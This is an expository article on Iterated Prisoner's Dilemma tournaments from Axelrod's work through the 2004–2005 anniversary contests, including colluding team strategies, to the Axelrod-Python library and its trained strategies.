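# Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments after Axelrod, and the Axelrod Python library

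## The game, Axelrod's two tournaments and what they left untested

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, a prosecutor questions two accomplices in separate cells. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

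In 1980 Robert Axelrod, of the University of Michigan, published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly against one another. A very short program called Tit for Tat won both, and Axelrod drew general advice from its success on dealing with a partner who may be an exploiter.

### The payoffs, and what repetition changes

Axelrod used these payoffs, which are still standard. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

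| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four values have standard letters: T (temptation) is the 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) the 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) the 1 for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) the 0 for cooperating against a defector. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so two players who each reason correctly get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

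A second condition, 2R > T + S, matters once the game repeats. It ensures that two players score more by both cooperating every move than by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points a move, against 3 for steady cooperation.

In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. Whether this gives them a reason to cooperate depends on what they know about when the match ends. If both know that it lasts exactly 200 moves, neither has a reason to cooperate on move 200, because the other can't respond afterward. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate on move 199 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people do not play this way, except in the last few rounds.

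The argument cannot start if the players do not know which move is the last. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) uses w for the weight of the next move relative to the present one, which can reflect the chance that there will be a next move. Suppose w = 0.9 and the opponent plays Tit for Tat, meaning that it cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Constant defection earns 5 on the first move and 1 on every later move, for a total weighted value of 5 + 9 = 14. Alternating defection with cooperation is worth about 26. With these payoffs, cooperation is a best reply to Tit for Tat as long as w is at least two thirds. Below that, later moves count too little for the threat of retaliation to deter defection.

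Axelrod proved that when w is high enough, no strategy, including Tit for Tat, is best against every opponent. For example, the best reply to a program that always defects is to always defect, but the best reply to one that cooperates until the first defection and never again is to never defect. How well a strategy does therefore depends on the strategies it meets, which is a good reason to compare strategies in a tournament.

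### The two tournaments

Axelrod (1980) presented the first tournament, in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, as a primer on playing the game well. The entrants were mostly academics in psychology, economics, political science, sociology and mathematics who had published on game theory. They submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperated half the time. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and Random in a round-robin, with matches of exactly 200 moves. Axelrod ran the round-robin five times and ranked the programs by average points per match.

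Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with 504 points. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, ten times as long as Tit for Tat, came second with 500. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, ignoring defections in the last couple of moves. The eight nice programs took the top eight places with at least 472 points each, and the widest gap in the table separated them from the best of the others, which scored 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against each other, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages.

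The ranking among the nice programs depended largely on two weak entries, especially one by Leslie Downing. Downing's program estimated how far its opponent's cooperation depended on its own. It began by assuming no dependence, so it defected on the first two moves. The replies from Tit for Tat and from Tideman and Chieruzzi's program pushed its estimates towards cooperation, but the other nice programs scored badly against it.

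Axelrod also found programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat had anyone entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. He had mailed it to the contestants as a sample entry.

All entrants to the second tournament had the analysis of the first. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, counted 62 entries, and adding Random brought the total to 63 strategies. Most entries came from computer hobbyists recruited through magazines for users of small computers, and entrants ranged from a ten-year-old to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. This time the players did not know how long a match would last. The announced rules gave each match a 0.00346 chance of ending at each move, for a median length of 200 moves, but Axelrod drew five lengths once and used them for every pair. His article lists only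 four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308). Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, used the reported average of 151 to work out that the fifth was 156.

The rules let people submit a program that someone else had written, yet only Rapoport sent in Tit for Tat. It won again, averaging 434.73 points a match against 433.88 for the runner-up, by Danny Champion. Full cooperation would have earned 453 points a match. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom 15.

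Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament, but when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it finished 24th. Part of the reason was a program called Tester, which defected on the first move to see what would happen. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated once and played Tit for Tat from then on; otherwise it soon settled into defecting on every other move. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliated.

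Axelrod then checked how much Tit for Tat's win depended on the mix of entries. He built six hypothetical tournaments that gave much more weight to particular types of program, and Tit for Tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Tit for Tat still led after 1,000 generations. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, increased its share for about 200 generations and then died out along with the weak programs it had exploited.

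### Why Axelrod thought Tit for Tat won

Knight and colleagues sum up Axelrod's explanation of Tit for Tat's success in five properties, a list that combines the four traits and the four pieces of advice in his 1984 book. Tit for Tat is nice. It is provocable, since it answers a defection at once, and forgiving, since it cooperates again after the opponent cooperates once. It is not envious, meaning that it does not aim to beat its opponent. It is also simple, so an opponent can work out how it plays.

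The tournaments do not support all five equally. Niceness has the strongest statistical support, with a correlation of 0.58 between being nice and scoring well in the second tournament. The case for provocability rests mostly on how Tester and similar programs exploited patient opponents. Forgiveness helped in the first tournament, where the program that never forgave came seventh of the eight nice ones, but the results for Tit for Two Tats show that the right amount depends on which other programs are entered. Simplicity has the weakest support. Axelrod found no relation between a program's length and its score in either tournament, and the case for simplicity rests on Tit for Tat's own success and the poor showing of some elaborate rivals.

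Tit for Tat is not envious, in the sense that it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Players who make the same choice on a move earn the same score, and when one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 points more. Tit for Tat defects only on the move after its opponent does, so by the end of a match the opponent has defected either equally often or, if it defected on the last move, once more. Tit for Tat therefore finishes either level or 5 points behind.

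A small hypothetical tournament shows how such a program can still come first. Three copies of Tit for Tat and one program that always defects play each other in 200-move matches. The defector wins all three of its matches 204 to 199 but comes last, with 612 points. Each Tit for Tat loses to the defector but scores 600 against each of the other two copies, for a total of 1,399.

### What one mistake does

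Tit for Tat's prompt retaliation becomes a weakness when moves can go wrong. Noise is a small probability that a chosen move is flipped, so that a program set to cooperate defects by accident, or the reverse. Two Tit for Tat players without noise earn 3 a move for ever. Suppose that the first player's second move is flipped:

| Move | First player | Second player | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
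| 2 | defects (flipped) | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

Each keeps copying the other's last move, so the defection passes back and forth and both now average 2.5 points a move. Another flip ends the alternation and is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or to mutual defection, which earns each player 1 point a move. A flip in either of those states starts the alternation again. In the long run, the pair spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, and average 2.25 points, the same as two players tossing coins. This holds for any error rate above zero and below one half, though rarer errors make the decline slower. Even at an error rate of 1%, two players making 400 choices in a 200-move match can expect about four flips.

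Something similar happened without noise in the first tournament. Johann Joss's entry played Tit for Tat but defected at random after a tenth of its opponent's cooperations. In one match against Tit for Tat, a random defection on move 6 started an alternation, and another on move 25 led to mutual defection for the rest of the match. Joss's entry won 241 to 236, a low score for both.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and sometimes after its opponent defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, it forgives a defection with probability one third, according to the formula in *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies. When two such players meet, the retaliation that follows an accidental defection tends to end after a few moves.

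Axelrod later reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread the other's choice. To his surprise, Tit for Tat still came first, because many of its rivals were less forgiving and recovered from errors less often. That result counts in its favour, but the rerun used the old programs, whose authors had no reason to prepare for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a separate tournament by Donninger in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit for Tat came sixth of 21, behind Tit for Two Tats and two versions of Downing's program.

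### What the design left untested

Neither tournament was therefore a contest among programs written to cope with noise. Neither had an author with many entries, either. The scoring made sense if every program played for its own total, and authors with so few entries had little scope to do anything else. Only one name on the second tournament's list, Mark Batell's, appears on two programs, which finished 36th and 47th. But a program that defects against a cooperating opponent earns 5 points a move, far more than it would from mutual cooperation, while the opponent earns 0. An author with enough entries could write some of them to keep cooperating so that another could collect those points, as teams did in 2004.

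The field in the second tournament was also rather friendly. Of its 62 entries, 39 were nice, and the average score rose to 2.60 a move from 2.10 in the first, as one would expect from entrants who had read that nice strategies did well. Axelrod's hypothetical tournaments and simulated generations changed the proportions of these programs without adding new ones, so they provide little evidence of how Tit for Tat would do among strategies that nobody had submitted.

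Some types of strategy were not yet known in 1980. William Press and Freeman Dyson described one type, zero-determinant strategies, in 2012. Such a strategy sets its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round so that the two players' long-run average payoffs obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the opponent does. One example, Extort-2, cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 1/3 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, its average payoff exceeds 1 by twice as much as its opponent's does.

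It was also unclear whether rerunning the tournaments would give the same results. Tit for Tat led the second tournament by 0.85 points a match, about a fifth of one per cent. Some programs made random choices, and each pair played five matches, which left a good deal to luck. The results are hard to check because the first tournament's code is lost and only the entrants' Fortran programs are available from the second.

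## The 2004 and 2005 anniversary tournaments and the teams that won

The computer scientists Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised two competitions, in 2004 and 2005, to mark twenty years of Axelrod's work. They kept Axelrod's payoffs and round-robin format, but added a league with noise and openly invited entrants to submit several programs, both of which his tournaments had lacked. Entrants could submit any number of programs in 2004 and up to 20 in 2005.

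Each competition had several leagues. The standard league repeated Axelrod's game. The noisy league flipped a small share of moves, one in ten in 2005. A multiple-choice league allowed levels of cooperation between full cooperation and full defection, with corresponding payoffs. In 2005 the organisers added a league limited to one entry per author, which was meant to keep teams out. Teams won the standard and noisy leagues in both years.

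| League | Programs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, standard | 223 | Leader of a Southampton team |
| 2004, noisy | 223 | Leader of a Southampton team |
| 2005, standard | 192 | Leader of the CosaNostra team, from Graz |
| 2005, noisy | 165 | Leader of the Southampton team |
| 2005, one entry per author | 50 | APavlov, an individual program |

### A field half full of teammates

Rogers, Dash and colleagues in the Southampton group described their method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). They say they entered four teams of 28 programs in 2004. That total of 112 was just over half the field. Press reports gave a figure of 60, which Agoraphilia's *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) quoted.

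*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, reproduces the top of the results table from the 2004 standard tournament. Southampton programs took the first three places, with scores of 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511. Grim, a standard program that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the match, came fourth with 100,611. Slany and Kienreich's own OmegaTitForTat, a more forgiving variant of Tit for Tat, came fifth with 100,604.

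Grim's high place owed a lot to the Southampton programs. Most of them defected against every outsider, and the best reply to constant defection is to always defect. Grim does so after one defection and earns 1 point a move from then on. OmegaTitForTat repeatedly tried cooperating and scored 0 each time. Grim's narrow lead over OmegaTitForTat is doubtful, though, because Grim's matches were on average 0.92% longer. Adjusting for that would give OmegaTitForTat about 101,530 points and put it ahead.

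Southampton's winning entry scored 16% higher than Grim in this table. Rogers and colleagues report a 13% margin over the best rival, which must come from another set of results, probably the noisy league.

### How the Southampton programs recognised one another

Two programs in a match can communicate only through their moves, so the Southampton programs used their opening moves as a signal. Each began with a fixed code word, whatever the opponent did, and compared the opponent's opening with the code words of its own team. The leader had one code word and the helpers had another. After the opening, they played as follows:

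| | Against the leader | Against a helper | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Cooperates (with a copy of itself) | Defects | Cooperates twice, then plays Tit for Tat |
| **Helper** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

A helper therefore gives the leader 5 points a move and holds any outsider to at most 1. In the competitions, the programs also kept checking their opponents after the opening moves. If a supposed helper defected more often than noise would explain, a real helper began to defect too. An impostor could exploit a helper only by playing the leader's code word, which it had little chance of learning in a single match.

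A longer code word makes it easier to tell rivals from teammates, but noise is more likely to corrupt it. The team uses two of the 2^L possible openings of L moves, so the probability of telling a rival from a teammate, averaged over all choices of code word, is 1 − 2/2^L. Two teammates recognise each other only if all 2L of their opening moves come out as intended, which happens with probability (1 − g)^(2L) if noise flips each move with probability g.

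With a noise rate of g = 0.1, a three-move code word distinguishes rivals from teammates with probability 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and teammates recognise each other with probability 0.9^6 = 0.531. With seven moves, these probabilities are 1 − 2/128 = 0.984 and 0.9^14 = 0.229. In simulations, the best length was about seven moves without noise and three with it. Even with three moves, noise prevented teammates from recognising each other nearly half the time.

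Rogers and colleagues saw that engineers had already solved this problem for messages sent over unreliable lines. An error-correcting code uses only sequences that differ in several places, so a sequence with a few errors is still closest to the one intended. The Hamming code turns a four-bit code word into seven moves and can correct one flip. Recognition then requires at most one flip in each player's seven moves, which has probability (0.9^7 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6)² = 0.723. A longer code, called BCH after the initials of its inventors, turns five bits into 15 moves and corrects up to three flips.

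| Opening | Moves used | Tells a rival from a teammate | Teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code word, L = 3 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| Plain code word, L = 7 | 7 | 0.984 | 0.229 |
| Hamming code | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 |
| BCH code | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 |

Southampton used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005. The BCH code takes up 15 moves of a 200-move match, but its better recognition gains more points than those moves lose.

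Rogers and colleagues measured the effect by putting a leader and four helpers into a noisy tournament with 18 well-known strategies. The leader averaged 2.568 points a move, the team as a whole 2.349, and the best rival, Gradual, 2.218. Gradual punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections. A team member won 96% of 500 runs, compared with 48% when the team had only one helper. The leader played plain Tit for Tat against outsiders, a strategy that came sixth in the same field without a team.

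Results from the 2005 noisy league support the value of error correction. Au and Nau, two competitors from the University of Maryland, calculated in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006) how often each leader defected while its own helper cooperated. This happened on 64% of moves for Southampton, 47% for a team entered by Jia-Wei Li, and only 10% for CosaNostra, whose recognition signal had no protection against noise. CosaNostra's leader and helpers defected against each other on 77% of their moves.

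### CosaNostra, and how many helpers a leader needs

Without noise, CosaNostra did much better and won the 2005 standard league with 20 helpers. Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich called its leader the Godfather and its helpers Hitmen. The Godfather opens by cooperating and the Hitman by defecting. The Godfather then uses its next two moves to signal whether they will identify themselves again after 8, 15, 19 or 26 moves. In between, the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates. If either departs from the pattern, the Hitman defects for the rest of the match and the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat. Repeating the check at intervals that an outsider cannot predict makes it hard for a rival to take over a Hitman by luck.

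Slany had entered an earlier version of this team in a competition in 1988. The French computer scientists Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu published a similar idea in 1993. Their helpers defected for 50 moves and then cooperated unconditionally. Players in that game could leave a match early for 2 points per remaining move, and most did so when faced with constant defection. The helpers relied on this because they did not recognise their opponents. The leader stayed, identified the helper and exploited it from then on.

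Slany and Kienreich also worked out how large a team has to be. Suppose that n programs take part, m of them helpers, and that the best outsider averages A points a move. The leader averages B against outsiders, where B is less than A, and T against its helpers. If the helpers treat outsiders normally, the leader collects B(n − m) + Tm and the best outsider An. The leader comes out ahead if

m > n(A − B)/(T − B).

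With A = 3, B = 2.5, T = 5 and n = 100, this gives m > 20, so the leader needs 21 helpers to beat a program that would otherwise outscore it by half a point per move. CosaNostra's helpers also defect against outsiders, which lowers the rival's total and changes the condition to m > n(A − B)/(T − B − P + A), or m > 11.1, so 12 helpers are enough. A leader that plays as well as the best outsider needs only one helper, whether or not that helper defects against outsiders.

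These formulas assume that recognition always works and ignore the moves it takes, so they suit standard leagues better than noisy ones. They also explain why Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 helpers for another of their leaders in 2004, though the organisers admitted only one helper.

### The best individual programs

OmegaTitForTat can escape the cycles of retaliation that trap Tit for Tat. It plays Tit for Tat but counts how many times in a row the opponent has switched moves. When the count reaches three, it cooperates twice, whatever the opponent does. Against a version of Tit for Tat that opens with a defection, the two programs alternate between cooperating and defecting for four moves. OmegaTitForTat then cooperates on moves 5 and 6, and both cooperate from move 6 onwards. One cooperative move would not be enough, since it could be the next step of the alternation.

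OmegaTitForTat uses a second counter to identify opponents that play at random or try to exploit it. The counter goes up when the opponent changes its move or fails to match OmegaTitForTat's previous one, and down when the opponent cooperates twice in a row. When the counter reaches eight, OmegaTitForTat defects for the rest of the game.

In the one-entry league, OmegaTitForTat came second, 1.2% behind Li's APavlov. In the Axelrod-Python library's version, APavlov plays Tit for Tat for six moves, then classifies the opponent by its last six moves and repeats this every six moves. If the opponent has cooperated throughout, APavlov continues with Tit for Tat. If the opponent has defected throughout or fits no known pattern, APavlov defects. If defection and cooperation have alternated, APavlov cooperates twice to restore cooperation, much as OmegaTitForTat does. Both programs build on Tit for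 Tat by adding a way to decide whether to try to restore cooperation or to defect.

Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, the best program without helpers in the 2005 noisy league, took this further. It builds a few rules to predict the opponent's reply to each outcome of the previous move. When a reliable rule fails, the program carries on as before for a few moves. If the odd behaviour stops, the program treats it as noise; otherwise, it revises the rule. The best version averaged 408.0 points a match and came third, behind the leaders from Southampton (433.8) and Li's team (414.1). Tit for Tat came 33rd of 165 with 388.2, almost level with Tit for Two Tats. In this noisy league, working out whether a defection was an accident was more effective than tolerating a fixed number of defections.

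### Why it is hard to keep teams out

A limit of one entry per author works only if each author is a real, separate person. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich tested this by entering two colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and putting deliberate mistakes in the email they sent as him. The organisers apparently did not notice, and one of the two programs came fifth in the 2005 standard league.

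It is just as easy to suspect collusion where there was none. In the one-entry league, two programs near the bottom of the table switched to constant cooperation after certain openings, which raised the scores of both APavlov and Slany and Kienreich's own program, OmegaTitForTat. Slany and Kienreich first suspected that the two programs were APavlov's helpers. They later concluded that this was most likely wrong, and that APavlov and OmegaTitForTat had triggered the switch by chance through ordinary attempts to establish cooperation.

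They also proved that no general method can detect collusion from programs' source code. In their definition, two programs collude if, after i initial moves, one defects j times in a row while the other cooperates j times. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program M, suppose one player first runs M and, if M stops, cooperates i times and then defects j times, while another player always cooperates. The two collude exactly when M stops, so a general test for collusion would also solve the halting problem.

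The definition is narrow, as Slany and Kienreich partly acknowledge. It counts a program that always defects and one that always cooperates as colluding, even if their authors worked independently. It misses teammates that cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, and those that occasionally interrupt the exploitation with other moves. It also doesn't require the programs to recognise each other, or even to respond to each other's moves. The difficulty in the proof also comes from programs that may run for ever without choosing a move, but an organiser can set a time limit, run the 200 moves and read the record. The organiser still can't tell from the record whether the authors planned the pattern, and the false alarm over APavlov is better evidence of that problem than the theorem is. Slany and Kienreich expected such cooperation to appear unplanned once people bred strategies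 by artificial evolution, and strategies trained for the Axelrod-Python library later did develop recognition signals.

### Whether the teams really won

The University of Southampton's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), quoted team member Nick Jennings as saying that the team's solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". Bloggers objected within days. *Tit for Tat*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argued that the team had exploited a rule that rewarded only the best single score. According to the post, the average Southampton program had scored lower than Tit for Tat. Patri Friedman, commenting on the same news under Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), added that the extra entries had used no resources, whereas real followers who make sacrifices do.

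The objection is right for play without noise. When a leader exploits a helper, the two earn a combined 5 points a move, while two Tit for Tat players earn 6. Exploitation raises the leader's score but lowers the pair's total, so it makes sense only if the leader's score matters more than the team's.

Noise lowers the average score of two Tit for Tat players to 2.25 points each, or 4.5 between them. At a noise level of one in ten, a leader and helper who have recognised each other earn about 4.8 together, and two helpers who cooperate regardless of accidents earn about 5.8. A team can therefore gain as a whole, as it did in the Southampton simulations, where it averaged 2.349, well above the best rival's 2.218. The CITP blogger had asked in the comments for a team that did better on average than if all its members had played Tit for Tat. The simulated team probably meets that test, since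 Tit for Tat averaged 2.245 in the same field without a team.

The result was different in the actual 2005 noisy league. Au and Nau averaged each leader's score with those of its helpers and got 379.9 points a match for Southampton and 351.7 for Li's team. Both averages are far below their own program's 408.0, and Southampton's is also below Tit for Tat's 388.2. In the simulation, the team made up 22% of the field and faced no rival teams and no opponent as good at handling noise as the Derived Belief Strategy. In the league, the team made up 12% of the field and faced two other teams whose helpers defected against it. Twenty copies of Tit for Tat might have scored differently from the single copy in the league, but the result is still strong evidence against the claim that the method benefits the whole team.

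The win also depended on team size. Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, recalculated the league after removing equal numbers of helpers from the three teams. The Derived Belief Strategy overtook Li's leader once three helpers per team were removed, and Southampton's once nine were removed. Au had an interest in the result. Au had also entered 20 programs, but removing them lowered most other entrants' scores, so they had not been helping by holding down rivals' scores.

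Another way to test the objection is to change the format so that helpers' low scores count against the team. Rogers and colleagues tried three such formats, which an earlier group had found moderately effective against teams in play without noise. In the ecological format, high scorers multiply from one round to the next until a single strategy fills the field. The other two remove the lowest scorer after each round, judged either on all rounds so far or on the latest round alone. With noise and four helpers, a team member won this often:

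| Format | Team wins |
|---|---|
| Single round-robin | 96% |
| Ecological | 94% |
| Remove the worst over all rounds | 100% |
| Remove the worst of the latest round | 55% |

The team survives because its helpers score well. They ranked just below the leader in the simulations, so the rules eliminated other programs first. In the 2005 noisy league, the Southampton helpers averaged about 377 points, less than Tit for Tat but more than the field's average of roughly 350, which follows from Au and Nau's breakdown of outcomes. The elimination rules would not have removed them first in that league either, though their margin was much smaller than in the simulations.

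None of these formats lets a helper change its behaviour. The Three-Toed Sloth blog's *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) pointed out that a helper gains nothing from serving the leader. A mutant that recognised the leader and defected against it, but played Tit for Tat with everyone else, should outscore obedient helpers and displace them, and the leader would then lose its supply of points. The exception is when the leader and helpers are relatives, as in an ant colony, because a helper's sacrifice can spread genes that it shares with the leader. In the tournaments, helpers served the leader because the same author wrote them all and needed only one to win.

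## The Axelrod Python library and its tournaments with hundreds of strategies

By the 2010s researchers had proposed hundreds of strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody could say with much confidence which were good. One reason, according to Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) in *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, was that researchers often tested a new strategy only against rivals they had picked themselves. Another was that few published their code or described their strategy precisely enough for others to reproduce it. Of the well-known earlier tournaments, only Axelrod's second had its full source code available.

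A strategy's ranking in a tournament can depend on which others enter. In a tournament among Tit for Tat, a program that always cooperates and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting, the alternating program wins. It averages 4 points a move against the cooperator and 2.5 against Tit for Tat, while Tit for Tat averages 3 against the cooperator and 2.5 against the alternating program. An author who tested the alternating program against only these two rivals could report that it finished ahead of Tit for Tat.

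Gradual, a program that answers each new defection with a longer run of defections, shows the problem with publishing a strategy without its code. Its inventors published a description and a table of scores in 1997. Years later, one of them told the maintainers of the Axelrod-Python library about a second version. The two versions differ in whether Gradual counts defections that the opponent makes during a punishment or during the two cooperations that follow it. Axelrod-Python now includes both under separate names.

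### How the library works

Vincent Knight of Cardiff University, Owen Campbell, Marc Harper and others built the library as free, open-source software. By 2016 it had 139 strategies and 26 contributors, including a 15-year-old student and an undergraduate who had hardly programmed before. The code example in Axelrod-Python's *Welcome to the documentation for the Axelrod Python library* now counts 243 strategies.

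Each strategy is a short piece of Python code that receives the history of the match and returns a move. Grim, for example, only checks whether the opponent has ever defected. Each strategy has labels that record whether it makes random choices, how many past moves it uses and whether it relies on knowing the length of the match. Organisers can use these labels to exclude strategies that would break a tournament's rules.

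A match object plays two strategies against each other for a set number of moves. A tournament object runs every pairing, repeats the round-robin as many times as the user wants, and collects the scores. The user can add noise or give each match a fixed chance of ending after every move. The user can also expand a demonstration with a few players into a tournament among most of the library's strategies by changing one line of code.

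Every new strategy must come with a test that feeds it particular histories and checks its replies. The tests run again whenever someone changes the library, and they now cover all of its code. But they can't show that a strategy matches what its inventor intended; for example, both versions of Gradual pass their tests.

### Letting an algorithm design the strategies

With so many opponents in one place, people could search for good strategies by computer instead of inventing them. A strategy found this way already led the library's own tournament in 2016. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) was the first large study of the method.

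Their most successful design was a lookup table. The program chooses each move based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. Each of these six moves is either cooperation or defection, so the table has a reply for each of 2^6 = 64 possible situations. Training means choosing the 64 replies. There are 2^64 ways to do that, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to try.

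An evolutionary algorithm searches a small part of that space. By default, it starts with 40 candidate tables and plays each against the training opponents many times. It keeps the ten with the best average scores and replaces the other 30 with variants, made by combining parts of good tables and changing entries at a mutation rate of 10%. It then plays the matches again. After 500 generations, it has tried roughly 15,000 tables.

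Harper and colleagues also trained finite state machines, neural networks and hidden Markov models. A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. Each neural network uses a single small layer of artificial neurons to compute its move from 17 facts about the match, such as the opponent's total defections. A hidden Markov model is like a finite state machine, except that it chooses its moves and next states at random, with set probabilities.

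The test was a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-move matches, repeated 50,000 times because 53 of the strategies made random choices. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The lookup table came first with an average of 2.955 points a move, and Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. But the margins were small. OmegaTitForTat, the hand-written program from the anniversary tournaments, came 15th with 2.841, 4% behind the winner.

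The best trained strategies never defect first, and they settle into mutual cooperation with one another. They also retaliate quickly and exploit weak opponents. The clearest example is a trained strategy that came tenth using only the previous move. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and forgives an opponent's defection about half the time, which makes it more generous than Tit for Tat. But if it defects and the opponent cooperates, it defects again, whereas Tit for Tat would go back to cooperating.

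Scoring well had little to do with beating opponents. In a typical tournament, Always Defect outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents but ranked far below the top in points. The lookup table outscored only about 48. In an earlier tournament of 19 strategies, which Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012, the zero-determinant strategy Extort-2 came second in matches won but 18th in average score.

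This test is weakened because Harper and colleagues had trained the strategies against much of the field they then faced. They acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. They had trained most of the strategies on an earlier version of the library, without several of the later entrants, so the test was close to a repeat of the training but not identical. The lowest-placed of the 11 also led the best hand-written program by only 0.007 points a move. The result shows that a search against a known field can beat human designers on that field. A harder test would use opponents from elsewhere, such as the Fortran entries from Axelrod's second tournament that Knight and colleagues restored in 2025.

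### Noise, and the program that waits

In a second set of 50,000 tournaments, Harper and colleagues flipped 5% of moves. This time Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), a hand-written program, came first. It had been the best program without helpers in the 2005 noisy league. DBS averaged 2.573 points a move, won about four tournaments in five and never finished below third. Two strategies trained with noise came next, averaging 2.534 and 2.515, and the next best averaged 2.410.

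DBS does well because it waits a few moves to see whether an unexpected defection was an accident, whereas Tit for Tat would retaliate at once. It loses a few points by waiting if the opponent really has switched to defecting.

The lookup table that won without noise did not finish in the top 15 in the noisy tournament. Harper and colleagues suggest that two recent moves provide too little information when an accident, a probe and a retaliation can look alike. The table also relies on the opponent's first two moves for the whole match. At 5% noise, at least one of those moves is flipped in nearly a tenth of matches, and the table cannot correct the error.

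DBS took about six times as long to run as one of the trained finite state machines. It also does not win at 1% noise with its default settings, which include an expected amount of noise that Harper and colleagues did not adjust.

### Training in a population, and the return of recognition signals

A tournament rewards a high score against everyone else, but evolution also depends on how a strategy does against copies of itself. Knight, Harper and colleagues studied this in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), using the Moran process, a simple model of a fixed-size population. In each round, every member plays every other. The model then copies one member, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a member chosen at random. This continues until only one strategy is left.

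They ran the process for all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14. They measured how often a single newcomer took over a population (invasion) and how often a population eliminated a single newcomer (resistance). If the two strategies were equally good, a newcomer in a population of 14 would take over one time in 14, or 7%.

The best invader at that size was a finite state machine trained to score well in tournaments, which on average took over the population 21% of the time. Strategies of this kind never defect first, which helps them because most of an invader's opponents use a different strategy.

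The strategies that best resisted invasion instead opened with a recognition signal. Knight and colleagues trained three finite state machines for the Moran process itself, starting from populations split equally between the candidate and an opponent. Two of the three developed such a signal without anyone programming it. One opens with two cooperations and a defection, and cooperates afterwards only if the opponent has done the same. The other uses a cooperation followed by two defections. In populations of 14, they resisted invasion more than 99% of the time. Only Collective Strategy did better, and its designers, Jiawei Li and Graham Kendall, had deliberately given it such a signal.

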